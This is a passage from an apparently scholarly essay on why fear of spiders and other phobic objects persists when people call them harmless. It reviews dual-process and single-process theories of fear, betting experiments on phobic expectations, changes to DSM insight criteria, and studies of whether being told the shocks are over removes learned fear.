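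Barnard concedes much of this. He writes that ICS cannot make predictions by itself, and that a theorist has to add assumptions about the task, the person and what she has learned. He thinks the same is true of psychology in general, where small theories also depend on unstated assumptions. In the 1990s he and the computer scientist David Duke tried to remove the guesswork by expressing ICS as logical axioms, from which a conclusion about behaviour would either follow or not. Barnard now calls this a blind alley, because hardly any psychologists had the training or the wish to take it up. Even his old department, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, says on its page about ICS that the main ideas are simple but that it is very hard to think about how nine subsystems work together.

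ICS can still be tested. It rules out any emotion that comes straight from a proposition, and it implies that someone could change a fear by changing her posture, what she pictures or how her body feels, without changing her opinion. If only a change of opinion ever reduced fear, that would count against the theory. SPAARS is harder to refute. It has two routes to emotion, so Power and Dalgleish can assign a fear that yields to argument to one and a fear that resists it to the other. To avoid circularity, they would need some independent sign that an appraisal has become automatic, such as how often the person has made it or how quickly it comes.

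Recent clinical writing often uses the idea of levels without testing it. *Integrating Control-Mastery Theory and EMDR in the treatment of attachment-related trauma* describes patients who fear that needing other people will drive them away. They can see that their therapist has put up with their demands and criticism, yet the fear still feels true. According to the paper, experience with the therapist challenges the belief at one level, while the childhood memories that made it convincing remain untouched at another. This explanation is plausible but rests on clinical experience.

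A trial by Bączek, Karkosz and colleagues (2025) bears more closely on Brewin's claim that therapy leaves old memories unchanged. It compared two imagination-based treatments for people who were afraid of failure. In one, people relived a bad memory as it had happened, and in the other they imagined events going differently. Brief rises in bodily arousal, which the researchers took as a sign of surprise, went with greater improvement only among people who changed the story. Some memory researchers think surprise opens an old memory to revision, which would mean the treatment had rewritten the memory rather than added a competing one. But a surprising new version may also be easier to remember, which would help it compete with the old memory as Brewin's account requires, and arousal may show only that the person was fully engaged.

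### What the woman should do on each account

Teasdale and Barnard would expect the woman to bet sensibly on her neighbour's safety, because betting draws on her factual knowledge, which is accurate. They could also expect her to give a worrying answer if someone asked how likely a bite feels, since she might then consult her sense of the situation. A researcher who asked only that question would wrongly conclude that she believes the spider is dangerous. Brewin has more reason to think that her odds will depend on where she is. If seeing the spider brings back the frightening memory strongly enough, she may bet less confidently from the doorway than from the café.

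The theories also make different predictions about reassurance. In ICS, it should work when the fear depends mainly on a belief, as the student's did, and fail when most of the pattern comes from the senses and the body. Power and Dalgleish would expect it to remove the part of a fear that comes from appraising the situation and leave the automatic part. In Leventhal and Scherer's scheme, it could change the result of the check about what will happen next but leave the spider as sudden and unpleasant as before. Brewin makes the most distinctive prediction, that reassurance gives the woman a new memory without changing the old one, so it might calm her on the evening she hears it and do nothing for her a month later in somebody else's house.

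None of these theorists would rely on argument alone. Teasdale thought therapists should try to change the whole pattern, which might mean working with images or the body as well as evidence. Power and Dalgleish thought a new fear may respond to discussion, but an automatic one needs practice. Brewin would have the woman build up memories of spiders vivid enough to come to mind first, and would warn her that the old fear may still return.

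## One system that weighs probability, cost and past experience

Kahneman, Gendler, LeDoux and Teasdale all explain the woman's fear of the spider by dividing the mind, though they disagree about where to divide it. Some psychologists who study learning think one system is enough. On their single-process account, learned fear and stated expectation come from the same mechanism, which includes reasoning. They therefore face Hume's difficulty, since a person with one mechanism for both should fear only what she judges dangerous.

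### Learning what follows what

Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond (2009), in *The propositional nature of human associative learning*, argue that a person who repeatedly gets a shock after seeing a blue square comes to believe that a shock follows the square, and fears the square because she expects the shock. On the traditional view of conditioning, the brain automatically links things that occur together, so after enough pairings the sight of the square activates the memory of the shock and sets off fear, whatever the person thinks. Mitchell and his colleagues deny that people have any such mechanism.

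A belief can specify how two things are related, which a link between them cannot. *Bolstering the adaptive information processing model*, a review of theories behind trauma therapy, gives the example of believing that speaking up causes rejection or that it protects against rejection. Both beliefs link speaking up with rejection, but only the first is a reason to keep quiet.

If fear depends on belief, it should not matter how a person gets the belief. In 1937, Stuart Cook and Robert Harris told people that a shock would follow a green light, and the people's skin responded to the light even though no shock had ever followed it. According to Mertens and colleagues, such instructions also affect heart rate and the startle response. In *Safe From Harm*, an experiment on avoidance, people avoided a signal about equally whether they had felt the shock that came with it or only heard about it.

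Reasoning also seems to affect how much people sweat. If a light is paired with a shock several times, and then the light and a tone are paired with the same shock, people often show little fear of the tone alone. This is called blocking. The traditional explanation is that the light already predicts the shock, so there is nothing left to learn. Mitchell and Lovibond reported in 2002 that blocking of the skin response requires people to assume that two causes of shock produce a stronger shock together. People who assume this can infer that the tone is harmless, because adding it did not make the shock worse. Without the assumption, they can't tell whether the tone is harmless. An automatic link between the tone and the shock should not depend on this assumption.

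This evidence shows only that reasoning can produce fear. McAndrew (2015), in *An investigation of the Perruchet effect*, points out that dual-process theorists also accept this but add a second way of learning. To refute them, Mitchell and colleagues need to show that reasoning can account for every learned response.

### A small chance of something terrible

A single system could produce fear of something a person calls safe if the fear depends on both the probability of a bad outcome and how bad that outcome would be. Multiplying the two gives the expected cost of an action.

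Suppose a visitor to the glass walkway thinks there is a one in a million chance that the floor will break, and considers falling to her death ten million times as bad as a bee sting. The expected harm of stepping onto the glass is then ten stings. Walking past a beehive with an even chance of being stung has an expected harm of half a sting. She can sincerely say that the glass is almost certainly safe and still have twenty times as much reason to fear it as the bees.

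By the same reasoning, she should dread the drive to the canyon, which is more likely to kill her than the walkway. People also don't seem to multiply probability by cost when the outcome is frightening. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine paying to avoid a painful electric shock. People would typically pay 7 dollars to avoid a 1 per cent chance of the shock and only 10 dollars to avoid a 99 per cent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing 20 dollars, they would pay 1 dollar and 18 dollars. One system could still be weighing both probability and cost, but it would be giving small chances of a shock far too much weight.

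The spider is harder to explain because its bite is unlikely and would not be serious. If the woman thinks the chance of a bite is one in a thousand, and that a bite is a fifth as bad as a sting, the expected cost is one five-thousandth of a sting. She must therefore be dreading something else, perhaps that the spider will run up her arm. If she thinks the chance of that is one in ten, and finds it as bad as a hundred stings, the expected cost is ten stings, the same as for the walkway. Some people also find uncertainty hard to bear, which would raise the expected cost further.

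On this explanation, her fear is consistent with her judgement, because by "harmless" she meant only that the spider would not injure her. But a theorist can always account for the fear by assuming that she thinks some other outcome would be bad enough. To test the idea, a researcher would have to ask her beforehand to rate how likely that outcome is and how bad it would be, then use her ratings to predict how afraid she will be. If she dreads her own panic, the calculation explains why she stays at the door but not why spiders make her panic.

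### Different questions, different memories

*Tackling fear* (Boddez, Moors and colleagues, 2020) questions the assumption that fear simply increases with how strongly a signal brings something bad to mind. It suggests that fear also depends on how the person believes the two are related, and that her goals may be the main influence. The woman wants to keep the spider off her skin, while her neighbour wants to get it out of the house, so they may respond differently even if they agree about what it will do. But goals explain what people do better than they explain what people feel. When Gendler imagined crossing a glass bridge to reach her child, she expected that she would cross it but shudder.

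Memory could also produce a gap between fear and judgement. Mitchell and colleagues say that reasoning works together with unconscious processes of perception and memory retrieval. So, as in Brewin's account, the woman might reason from different memories in a café and at the living-room door.

Like Brewin's explanation, this one does not easily account for a woman who calls the spider harmless while trembling. A single-process theorist could answer that "Is it dangerous?" and "What is it about to do?" are different questions, so her answers need not conflict. Someone could test this by asking her, at the door, what she expects to happen in the next ten seconds. Critics may still think that unconscious retrieval amounts to a second system. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish the two because retrieval supplies material for reasoning but does not form links by itself.

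### Fear as an inference

A Bayesian version of the account treats fear as a conclusion drawn from past experience and new evidence. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, states how much the evidence should change a person's mind. The opinion she starts with is called her prior. In terms of odds, the rule is:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if there is danger ÷ probability of the evidence if there is none)*

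In Benbaji's example, Jane fears a puppy because a dog bit her in childhood. Suppose her prior odds are 99 to 1 that the puppy is dangerous, and that a dangerous puppy would snap at her in half of their meetings while a safe one never would. A calm meeting is half as likely if the puppy is dangerous as if it is safe, so each one halves the odds, and it takes seven to bring them below even. If a dangerous puppy would snap only once in ten meetings, each calm meeting multiplies the odds by 0.9, and Jane needs 44. She could therefore stay afraid for a long time without reasoning badly, especially if she rarely goes near dogs.

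Jane's fear might never fade if her prior also affects how she experiences the meetings. In 2021, the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called this a trapped prior. He drew on predictive processing, the theory that the brain predicts sensory signals and that experience is a compromise between the prediction and the actual signal. A strong enough prediction of danger can make a friendly dog look menacing. If Jane hears a playful growl as a threat, she may conclude that the meeting was 1.5 times as likely with a dangerous puppy as with a safe one. Her odds of danger then rise from 99 to 1 to about 149 to 1, although nothing bad happened.

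A careful reasoner would know that she finds every dog menacing, so finding this one menacing would not change her estimate of the danger. Jane instead counts her fear of dogs twice, once in interpreting the puppy's growl and again in drawing a conclusion from it.

Also in 2021, Omer Van den Bergh and colleagues suggested that anxious people follow a "better safe than sorry" strategy and take in little sensory detail, so that their priors, which are broad expectations of threat, determine what they experience. This proposal and Alexander's are theoretical, and the numbers in Jane's case are only illustrations.

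The Bayesian account explains why fear persists despite experience better than it explains why fear conflicts with judgement. Jane says the puppy is harmless, so she would not state odds anywhere near 99 to 1. Many predictive-processing theorists would say that the brain makes estimates at several levels, and that people can put only some of them into words. That would also explain why the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. The mind would then follow one rule of inference but reach more than one conclusion, a view closer to Teasdale and Barnard's than single-process theorists may want to accept.

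### When expectation falls and responses rise

In most experiments, repeated shocks would strengthen both an automatic link and a conscious expectation, so the results fit either theory. In 1985, the French psychologist Pierre Perruchet found a way to make one strengthen while the other weakened.

His participants heard a tone, which was followed half the time by a puff of nitrogen to the eye, and they knew these odds. The order was random, with runs of up to four tones followed by a puff and up to four without one. People tend to think that the longer a random run lasts, the more likely it is to end, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. After several puffs in a row, the participants rated another as less likely.

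A link should grow stronger during the same run. In the standard formula, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, each change in strength is proportional to the remaining distance to a limit. *Dissociating conscious expectancies from automatic-link formation in an electrodermal conditioning paradigm* (Perruchet, Grégoire and colleagues, 2015) includes a simulation in which strength runs from 0 to 1. Each pairing closes 8 per cent of the remaining distance to 1, and each tone alone removes 6 per cent of the current strength. Starting from 0.5, three pairings in a row raise the strength to 0.61, and three tones alone lower it to 0.42.

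Perruchet's participants blinked at the tone more often after a run of puffs and less often after a run without them, even though their stated expectation of a puff changed in the opposite direction. Other laboratories have repeated this result many times.

But blinking to protect the eye from a puff of gas isn't necessarily a sign of fear, and the results for sweating are less clear. In 1977, William Williams and William Prokasy found that skin responses mostly fell over runs of unpleasant events, in line with people's expectation of another. In a 2012 experiment by McAndrew and others, skin responses rose with longer runs of shocks and fell with longer runs without them, as a link would predict, but overall they were no higher after a shock than after no shock.

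Perruchet and colleagues suspected that the skin response simply weakens when an unpleasant event keeps recurring, and recovers during a rest. They played a tone to 23 students and followed it half the time with a loud burst of noise. A second group of 23 heard the same sequence with the same timing, except that silence replaced each tone the first group heard without noise. Every tone the second group heard was therefore followed by noise, so the gambler's fallacy could not apply.

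Responses fell slightly over runs of noise in the first group and more steeply at the same points in the second. When the researchers subtracted the second group's responses from the first group's, the difference rose over the runs, as it would if an automatic link were at work. The subtraction is questionable because the second group was always certain of the noise and sweated more. The difference in slope remained after a correction for this, but the researchers never asked participants what they expected.

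In her thesis, McAndrew found that the rise in sweating disappeared when she left out the signal, which supports a learned link. Her experiments on blinking and reaction times suggested that something besides a learned link contributes to those responses, possibly a brief after-effect of the last puff. She concluded that earlier researchers may have overstated the Perruchet effect, but that a single system cannot fully explain it.

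Grégoire, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Conscious expectancy rather than associative strength elicits brain activity*, used the same design to study 21 people in a brain scanner, with mild shocks. Each trial showed the same neutral face, and people expected a shock less after a run of shocks. Activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex followed these expectations. The main analysis found no region, the amygdala included, where activity increased as a strengthening link between face and shock would. An exploratory analysis of the last seconds before a possible shock found this pattern in the insula, a region involved in sensing the body, and in the visual cortex. The researchers measured neither sweating nor startle, and a brain region whose activity follows expectation doesn't necessarily produce fear.

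### Learning to fear without noticing

Mitchell and colleagues' view would also be harder to defend if people learned to fear a signal without noticing that it came before a shock. In 2010, Douglas Schultz and Fred Helmstetter reported this kind of learning. They showed people two striped patterns that were hard to tell apart, and gave a shock after only one of them. People expected a shock equally after both, but sweated more at the pattern followed by the shock.

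Six out of ten of the supposedly unaware participants turned out to have some idea of which pattern was which. In *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014) repeated the experiment and also measured startle. Sixteen people saw patterns that were easy to tell apart, and 18 saw the difficult ones. Only those who saw the easy patterns sweated more at the shock pattern than at the other. But those who saw the difficult patterns blinked harder at a sudden noise during the shock pattern, although they did not expect a shock more during it than during the other. Sevenster and colleagues concluded that fear learning involves at least two processes.

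The results don't fit that conclusion neatly. People with the easy patterns, who knew what was coming, showed the startle effect only early in the experiment, and the difference in sweating between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance. Other researchers had found that startle learned without awareness disappears as soon as the shocks stop, so it would be a poor model for a fear that lasts for decades.

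In 2020, Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard reviewed 41 studies of unaware fear learning. Studies with better methods were less likely to report it, and the review found no convincing evidence that it occurs. Explaining the woman's fear does not require unaware learning, however, because she knows that spiders frighten her.

Other findings suggest that the source of a fear does matter. In 2004, Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps compared people who had received shocks while seeing a picture, watched someone else receive them, or only been told to expect them. All three groups sweated at the picture when they could see it clearly. When a second image hid it almost at once, only those who had felt or watched the shocks still sweated at it. This matches what *Learning via instructions about observations* describes as the usual dual-process prediction, that words affect automatic reactions less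 than experience does. A single-process theorist could reply that felt and watched shocks leave more vivid memories.

*Associations and propositions* argues for two processes and adds that people with higher intelligence are no better at implicit learning, the kind they cannot explain. That would be surprising if implicit and explicit learning relied on the same reasoning, although tests of implicit learning are often too unreliable to reveal a link with intelligence.

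In *Link-based learning theory creates more problems than it solves*, Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond challenged their critics to describe the two systems precisely enough to test. The same complaint applies to their own single-system theory. *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?*, which examines whether receiving real shocks adds anything to being warned about them, concludes that both theories could explain either result.

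### The price of keeping away

If cost explains the woman's fear, she should bet confidently on her neighbour's safety and still pay a good deal to keep the spider off her own arm. Gendler would expect the same, so this bet does not help us choose between the two explanations. It would be more informative to offer her a bet on what the spider will do if she stands beside it for a minute, and to ask how bad that would be. A single-process theorist expects her to give a high probability, a high cost or both. If she gives low figures, accepts bets that match them and is still shaking, her fear is hard to explain on that theory.

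Reassurance should work to the extent that a person believes it and it concerns what she actually fears. Learning that house spiders do not bite will not help if she dreads the feel of one on her skin. When an experimenter announces that there will be no more shocks, people who believe it should stop sweating, and their blinks should return to normal strength. In the Bayesian version, reassurance is one more piece of evidence. If Jane's neighbour is ten times as likely to call the puppy safe when it is safe, his word lowers her odds of danger from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1. She would be less afraid but far from calm, and if she has only one set of odds, she should admit that she still has doubts.

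On this account, argument can change fear. It fails when the person does not believe it or when it is about the wrong question. Experience often works better because it bears directly on what the person expects to happen. If Jane has a trapped prior, a frightening meeting with the puppy could make her fear worse, so she should start with the puppy asleep on the far side of a park, where even she can see that it is calm.

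## Do frightened people really disbelieve in the danger?

Every explanation so far assumes that the woman believes her own statement that the spider is harmless. If she actually expects it to hurt her, her fear needs no special explanation, and recalcitrant fear may be rarer than philosophers and clinicians have supposed. People with phobias often give alarming answers when researchers ask what will happen if they meet the thing they fear.

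### What people with phobias expect

In *Phobic beliefs* (1995), Thorpe and Salkovskis challenged the common assumption that specific phobias involve little thought. They asked people with phobias how strongly they believed statements, such as "I would go mad", about what would happen to them when they met what they feared. Most of them strongly believed at least one. Thorpe and Salkovskis concluded that beliefs about harm play a major part in phobias.

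But going mad would be the person's own reaction to the spider, so someone could hold this belief and still know all the facts about house spiders. As Elsey points out, some of the other statements were not wholly irrational. People who said that they would scream or feel trapped may have predicted their own reactions accurately.

Arnoud Arntz and colleagues collected stranger beliefs in 1993, including the idea that a spider might hide and come back ten times as large. Mavromoustakos and colleagues found in 2016 that some people with a fear of flying thought their plane would probably crash five minutes after take-off. Elsey doubts that patients believe such things in the ordinary sense. It is easy to give patients the facts that would correct such ideas, but this rarely consoles someone who is truly frightened, and some patients are annoyed by the suggestion that they need to hear them.

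*Danger expectancies, self-efficacy and insight in spider phobia* (Jones and Menzies, 2000) is the most direct challenge to the woman's sincerity. Jones and Menzies questioned 15 people with a spider phobia, and a matched group without one, before, during and after a test of how much they would avoid a spider. Even away from the spider, the phobic group gave higher estimates of the chance of a bite and of the injuries it would cause. They also expected to be very anxious, and thought this anxiety more reasonable than the other group did. These answers do not fit Beck's idea that phobic people judge the danger accurately at a distance and lose that accuracy only as they get close.

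The study was small, and it compared the phobic group with other people, so it is weak evidence of how much danger the phobic group saw. Suppose one person puts the chance of a bite at one in twenty and another at one in a thousand. The first estimate is far too high, but the person who gave it could still sincerely conclude that there is little to be afraid of. A fear that persists despite that conclusion is recalcitrant.

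### Insight as a rule of diagnosis

Under DSM-IV, the diagnostic manual that the American Psychiatric Association published in 1994, clinicians could not diagnose a specific phobia in an adult who thought the fear was justified. *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Specific Phobia Comparison* (2016), from the US government health agency SAMHSA, gives the old wording: "The person recognizes that the fear is excessive or unreasonable." This requirement helped to separate phobias from delusions, in which a person is convinced that the threat is real. It also meant that studies of diagnosed patients were bound to find that they had this insight, because clinicians were not supposed to diagnose anyone who lacked it.

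The 2013 edition, DSM-5, dropped the requirement. The clinician must now judge the fear to be out of proportion to the actual danger and to the person's social and cultural setting. *Deconstructing the DSM-5* (King, 2013), an article for counsellors, attributes the change to evidence that people with these disorders often overestimate the danger. The World Health Organization's current classification, ICD-11, has a similar rule, according to *Taxonomy of anxiety disorders*. So a diagnosis of phobia no longer implies that the fear is recalcitrant.

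The change probably affected few patients. In 2010, Mark Zimmerman and colleagues published a study of 3,000 psychiatric outpatients and 1,800 people seeking weight-loss surgery. They assessed every criterion for specific phobia and social anxiety disorder, even in people who did not recognise that their fear was excessive. Fewer than 1 per cent in either group met every criterion except that one. About 12 per cent of the outpatients had had a specific phobia by the old rules, so at most about one in thirteen of those who otherwise qualified lacked insight. The share may be higher among all frightened people, since someone who thinks spiders really are dangerous has little reason to see a psychiatrist about it. Doctors still regard insight as normal, and the Merck Manual's *Specific Phobias* describes people with phobias as typically aware that their fear is unreasonable.

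These findings are compatible with those of Jones and Menzies because the questions were different. A person can greatly overestimate the chance of a bite and still agree that running out of the house is an excessive response. Such general agreement shows little about what she expects the spider to do.

### Forecasts for fifty patients

Elsey and the Amsterdam psychologist Merel Kindt suspected that frightened people, when asked for a probability, often report how likely the event feels. They thought the answers might change if people could win money by being right.

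Their first study, which Elsey describes in his thesis, used only questionnaires. The participants were 145 psychology students, some with a strong fear of spiders, heights or needles and others with little fear. They imagined standing in front of a large house spider, climbing three storeys up a ladder, or having an injection or blood test, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely various things were to happen to them.

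They then read that 50 phobic patients would soon face the same situation at a university clinic, and estimated how many would experience each outcome. Elsey told them that the most accurate forecaster would win 50 euros. But the patients did not exist, and he drew the winner at random. The table gives the median answers of the students who answered about spiders, with the forecasts converted to percentages.

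| Outcome | Chance for oneself, fearful students | Chance for oneself, other students | Forecast for patients, fearful students | Forecast for patients, other students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spider jumps on the person | 40.5 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| The person can't get it off | 32 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| The spider bites | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The person faints | 4 | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| It feels absolutely terrible | 70.5 | 0 | 87 | 93 |

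When they imagined themselves with the spider, the fearful students thought a jump far more likely than the others did, but the two groups made similar forecasts for the patients. Likewise, students who feared needles put their own chance of physical harm at 40 per cent, against 3 per cent for the others, but both groups forecast harm to 2 per cent of the patients. Students who feared heights were a partial exception, since they still forecast slightly more broken ladders than the others did.

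Even before any money was involved, half of the students who feared spiders put the chance of a bite below 10 per cent. They gave high estimates for the chance of the spider jumping on them and staying there. This fits the suggestion that a woman may call a spider harmless and still dread having it on her skin.

The study's weakness is that the forecasts concerned other people. A student might believe that spiders jump on her more than on anyone else, in which case both of her answers would be honest and consistent.

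### A hundred euros on the spider

To deal with this, the researchers had people bet on what a real spider would do to them. The thesis describes two such experiments, with 49 and 48 young women, and *Reality Cheque* (Gangadien, Schrijver and colleagues, 2025) reports three, with 49, 47 and 75 participants. The first two in the article are presumably the same as those in the thesis, with some more participants excluded, so they should not count twice as evidence.

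In the thesis version, the fearful women had scored in the top eighth of students on a spider questionnaire, and their average was similar to that of diagnosed patients. Each woman learned that in about ten minutes she would walk barefoot into an enclosure a little over two metres square, where a large spider sat under a transparent cover. She would stand on a floor grid, in the square next to the spider's, while someone removed the cover, and then touch the spider with a brush. A mark on the handle showed where to hold it so that her hand would be close to the spider.

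She first rated the chance of five events that an observer could check, such as the spider running onto her bare feet. Then she rated how tense, anxious and scared she was, and drew a line as long as she thought the spider was, partly to separate her ratings from the next task. Finally, she split 100 euros between betting that the event she had rated most likely would happen and betting that it would not. If the researchers drew her name at the end, she would win the amount she had put on the correct outcome.

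In the first experiment, the women did all this twice, once with the spider in another room and again while standing beside it. In the second, all the women were fearful, and half answered from another room and half beside the spider. Nobody had to touch the spider in the end. After the last bet, the women were told they could leave, and they watched a film of someone else doing the task, in which the spider ran away.

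Gangadien and colleagues report that the fearful participants gave much higher probabilities than the others, but that the two groups differed far less consistently in their bets, even when people were standing next to the spider. In the third experiment, participants could not base their bets on a probability they had already stated, and the difference in bets disappeared. This suggests that some of the fearful women in the earlier experiments bet that the spider would jump partly to be consistent with what they had just said. When the groups bet on a neutral matter, they followed similar strategies, so the fearful participants were not simply more cautious with money.

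In Elsey's analysis of the first two experiments, the more afraid the fearful women felt, the higher the probability they stated, with a rank correlation of 0.33 from another room and 0.45 beside the spider. Their stated probabilities were only weakly correlated with their bets (0.19 and 0.15). Women who did not fear spiders bet much more in line with the probabilities they had stated, especially from another room, where the correlation was 0.53.

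The experiments supported Beck only slightly. As he would expect, women who answered for the first time beside the spider stated somewhat higher probabilities than women who answered from another room. But their bets did not show the large gap between fearful and unafraid people that should appear if standing near a spider made fearful people misjudge the danger.

### What a bet measures

The payment rule is a problem for this conclusion. Elsey assumes that a woman earns most by betting according to what she believes, but that does not mean she should divide the money in proportion to the odds. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the spider will run onto her feet. If she bets 40 euros that it will and 60 that it won't, she can expect to win 40 per cent of 40 euros plus 60 per cent of 60, which is 52 euros. If she bets all 100 euros that it won't, she can expect to win 60.

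Under this rule, anyone who thinks an event is less likely than not should bet nothing on it. A woman who puts the chance of an event involving the spider at 40 per cent and another who puts it at 5 per cent would therefore both bet nothing. The participants may not have worked this out, and many people would hedge anyway. But two groups can make similar bets while holding different beliefs, and the neutral betting task does not rule that out.

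Economists have designed payment rules under which people do best by stating their true probability. These rules are harder to explain, and Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) found that they do not systematically work better than asking people what they believe without paying them. In a study of how researchers elicit beliefs online, Burdea and Woon (2022) suggest that good answers may depend less on the exact rule than on whether people understand the task and put effort into it. They say this effort leads people to "quantify or construct their beliefs". If that happened in Amsterdam, some of the women may not have worked out what the spider was likely to do until money was at stake.

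Five later online experiments from the same laboratory avoided the payment problem by using no actual bets. They included 560 people in the United States. In four of the experiments, people who feared spiders, needles or snakes imagined a close encounter and rated what might happen on the same scale from 0 to 100. Half of them first read an instruction to consider, before each answer, whether they would bet money on the event actually happening.

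The instruction lowered people's estimates of how likely events such as a bite or a jump were. About two times in three, a random person from the half who had not read it would give a higher estimate than a random person from the half who had. The instruction had much less effect on predictions about feelings, such as "I will be so scared that it just feels absolutely terrible". The results for spiders and needles were fairly clear, while those for snakes went the same way but came from only 55 people.

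In the remaining experiment, people who feared needles made the same forecasts for 50 patients, and this time the researchers asked them about the mismatch. Of 60 fearful participants, 32 thought they had probably given lower chances of harm for the patients than for themselves. They could answer that bad things really were more likely to happen to them than to other phobic people, but 29 said they knew such events were unlikely in reality. Another 26 had given at least one lower estimate for the patients but did not acknowledge it.

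### Fear of the feeling

In the same experiments, frightened people said whether they would find the danger or their own feelings worse. Among those who feared spiders, 95 per cent chose the feelings in one experiment and 89 per cent in another. For needles the figures were 90 and 82 per cent, and for snakes 75 per cent.

Earlier clinical studies had similar results. Richard McNally and Gail Steketee reported in 1985 that most of their patients with severe animal phobias mainly feared panicking, and that only a few feared what the animal would do. In a 2002 study by Joshua Lipsitz and colleagues, a quarter of patients with animal phobias were concerned about harm or catastrophe, and half about their emotional reaction, particularly disgust.

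*What's the Risk?*, a survey of about 630 people, also separated expected anxiety from expected danger. People's scores on questionnaires about fear of spiders, fear of snakes and worry explained 72 per cent of the differences in how anxious they expected to be near a spider. Similar scores explained only 30 per cent of the differences in how much danger they expected. The gap is less striking than it looks, because a questionnaire about fear of spiders largely measures how anxious spiders make a person.

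These people are mostly right about how they will react. Someone who has trembled at every spider for twenty years has good evidence that she will tremble at the next one, which is why betting did not change such predictions much. D'Arms and Jacobson had made the same observation about the nervous flyer who expects to panic on the plane.

People can miss out on rewards by avoiding such feelings. *The cost of fear* reports a virtual decision game in which 109 people with a spider phobia and 81 without one collected rewards. The groups showed no clear difference in a version without spiders, but the phobic players did much worse when the game included them. A spider on a screen can't bite anyone, so it is hard to explain the worse results by a belief about injury.

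Fear of the feeling explains why the woman avoids spiders but, like the single-process account, does not explain why they upset her. People can also exaggerate how bad the feeling will be, for example by thinking they could not bear it or that it would make them lose control. Some patients with a fear of heights worry that they will be so afraid that they fall or jump. That is a belief about danger, but the danger comes from the patients themselves.

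### One belief or two

Elsey thinks that many fearful people have both an irrational and a more realistic idea of the threat. He finds this compatible with Gendler's distinction between alief and belief, and with Brewin's account, in which the frightening memory comes back first and recalling the facts takes more effort. The correlations fit this well, since women's stated probabilities rose with their fear, as they would if the women consulted their feelings to answer, while their bets seem to have been based on something else.

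Her answers can also be explained without a second belief. Elsey and Kindt have suggested that people who state a probability may not be thinking of odds, and may choose a high number to convey how much the thought of the spider affects them. A woman who says "70" might mean roughly that a spider on her foot would be dreadful. On this account, she never believed it was likely, and the bet only made her read the question literally.

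Each woman in these experiments stated a probability, did something else for a few minutes and then placed a bet, so she could have changed her mind in between, or switched back and forth as Nussbaum suggests. Mugg's objection to Sloman's problems applies here too, since giving two answers in succession does not prove that a person holds two beliefs at once.

The answers depended heavily on how and when the researchers asked. Fearful women who answered a second time, now next to the spider, tended to give lower probabilities than they had from another room, perhaps because the first bet had made them notice the inconsistency. A short instruction to imagine a bet changed other people's estimates. Since their expectations shifted so easily, most of these people probably had no settled belief that the spider would attack. Schwitzgebel's description of someone in between believing and not believing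 fits them better, at least in what they expect the spider to do. It is harder to say whether the woman has any such expectation when nobody asks.

These findings have limits. The people in the betting experiments were students without a formal diagnosis, and those in the spider experiments in the thesis were all young women. They chose from the researchers' list of outcomes, none of which was likely to be the worst thing they could imagine. The online volunteers rated themselves as fearful. The online researchers also asked people how afraid they would be, but left the answers out of their planned analysis, so it is unclear whether thinking about a bet made anyone less afraid.

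Some frightened people fully believe in the danger. Elsey gives the example of a patient who thinks she is likely to meet a shark when swimming in European waters. If she would bet money on this, she is mistaken about sharks, and he suggests that information might be a good place to start. A patient who would bet against meeting a shark but still cannot get into the water already has that information, and he recommends direct experience for her.

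## Does being told you are safe remove the fear?

Most people with long-standing phobias heard the facts years ago, so researchers can hardly observe reassurance taking effect in them. Instead, they create a mild new fear in volunteers in the laboratory and then tell them that the danger is over. Psychologists call this instructed extinction.

### How the experiment works

Luck and Lipp (2016), in *Instructed Extinction in Human Fear Conditioning*, describe the procedure and review nearly eighty years of results. The procedure starts with ordinary fear conditioning. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sees two faces, eight times each. A shock always follows one of them, and the volunteer comes to sweat more at that face.

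The experimenter then tells half of the volunteers that there will be no more shocks, and often takes off the shock electrode to make this more convincing. He spends about as long checking the other half's electrodes but says nothing about shocks, because the interruption alone might calm or unsettle people. Both faces then appear again, without shocks, while the recording continues. At the end, the experimenter usually asks the reassured volunteers whether they believed him.

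The first showing after the announcement is the most informative, because the volunteer has heard the news but has not yet seen the shock face without a shock. If she no longer sweats more at it than at the other face, the words alone have removed the difference. If the difference only shrinks faster than usual over later showings, the words helped her learn from experience but were not enough by themselves.

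Stuart Cook and Robert Harris, who made people sweat at a green light by warning them of a shock, found in 1937 that telling people no more shocks would come greatly reduced a reaction they had learned from real shocks. A year later, O. H. Mowrer reported that he could switch such a reaction on and off by attaching and removing the electrode. Other researchers found that such announcements also weaken learned changes in heart rate and learned finger jerks. The effect is not always immediate. In the heart-rate experiment, people who had been told reacted like everyone else for the first five showings of the signal, then lost the reaction faster.

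Most of these shocks were at most unpleasant. In the 1960s, Bridger and Mandel used one that all their volunteers found very painful, and about a tenth of the volunteers refused to go on. In their 1964 experiment, some people received shocks with a coloured light and others only heard a warning about the light. The announcement removed the extra sweating in people who had only heard the warning, but not in those who had felt the shocks. But in their 1965 experiment, which also used painful shocks, the announcement did weaken the reaction. Two other teams found that the strength of the shock made no difference, but their volunteers had set the strongest level themselves, and it was not painful. A fear that began with a terrible accident may therefore respond less to reassurance than most of these experiments suggest.

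### Are snakes and spiders special?

Hugdahl and Öhman (1977), in *Effects of instruction on acquisition and extinction of electrodermal responses*, tested whether telling people that the shocks are over works as well for things that threatened our ancestors as for neutral shapes. One group saw pictures of a snake and a spider, another saw a circle and a triangle, and in each group a shock followed one of the two pictures. The experimenters then told half of each group that there would be no more shocks. This eliminated the extra sweating in response to the shape that had been paired with shocks, but did not affect the extra sweating in response to the snake or spider. Öhman and Mineka (2001) drew on findings like this in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* when they described the fear module as "relatively impenetrable to cognitive control".

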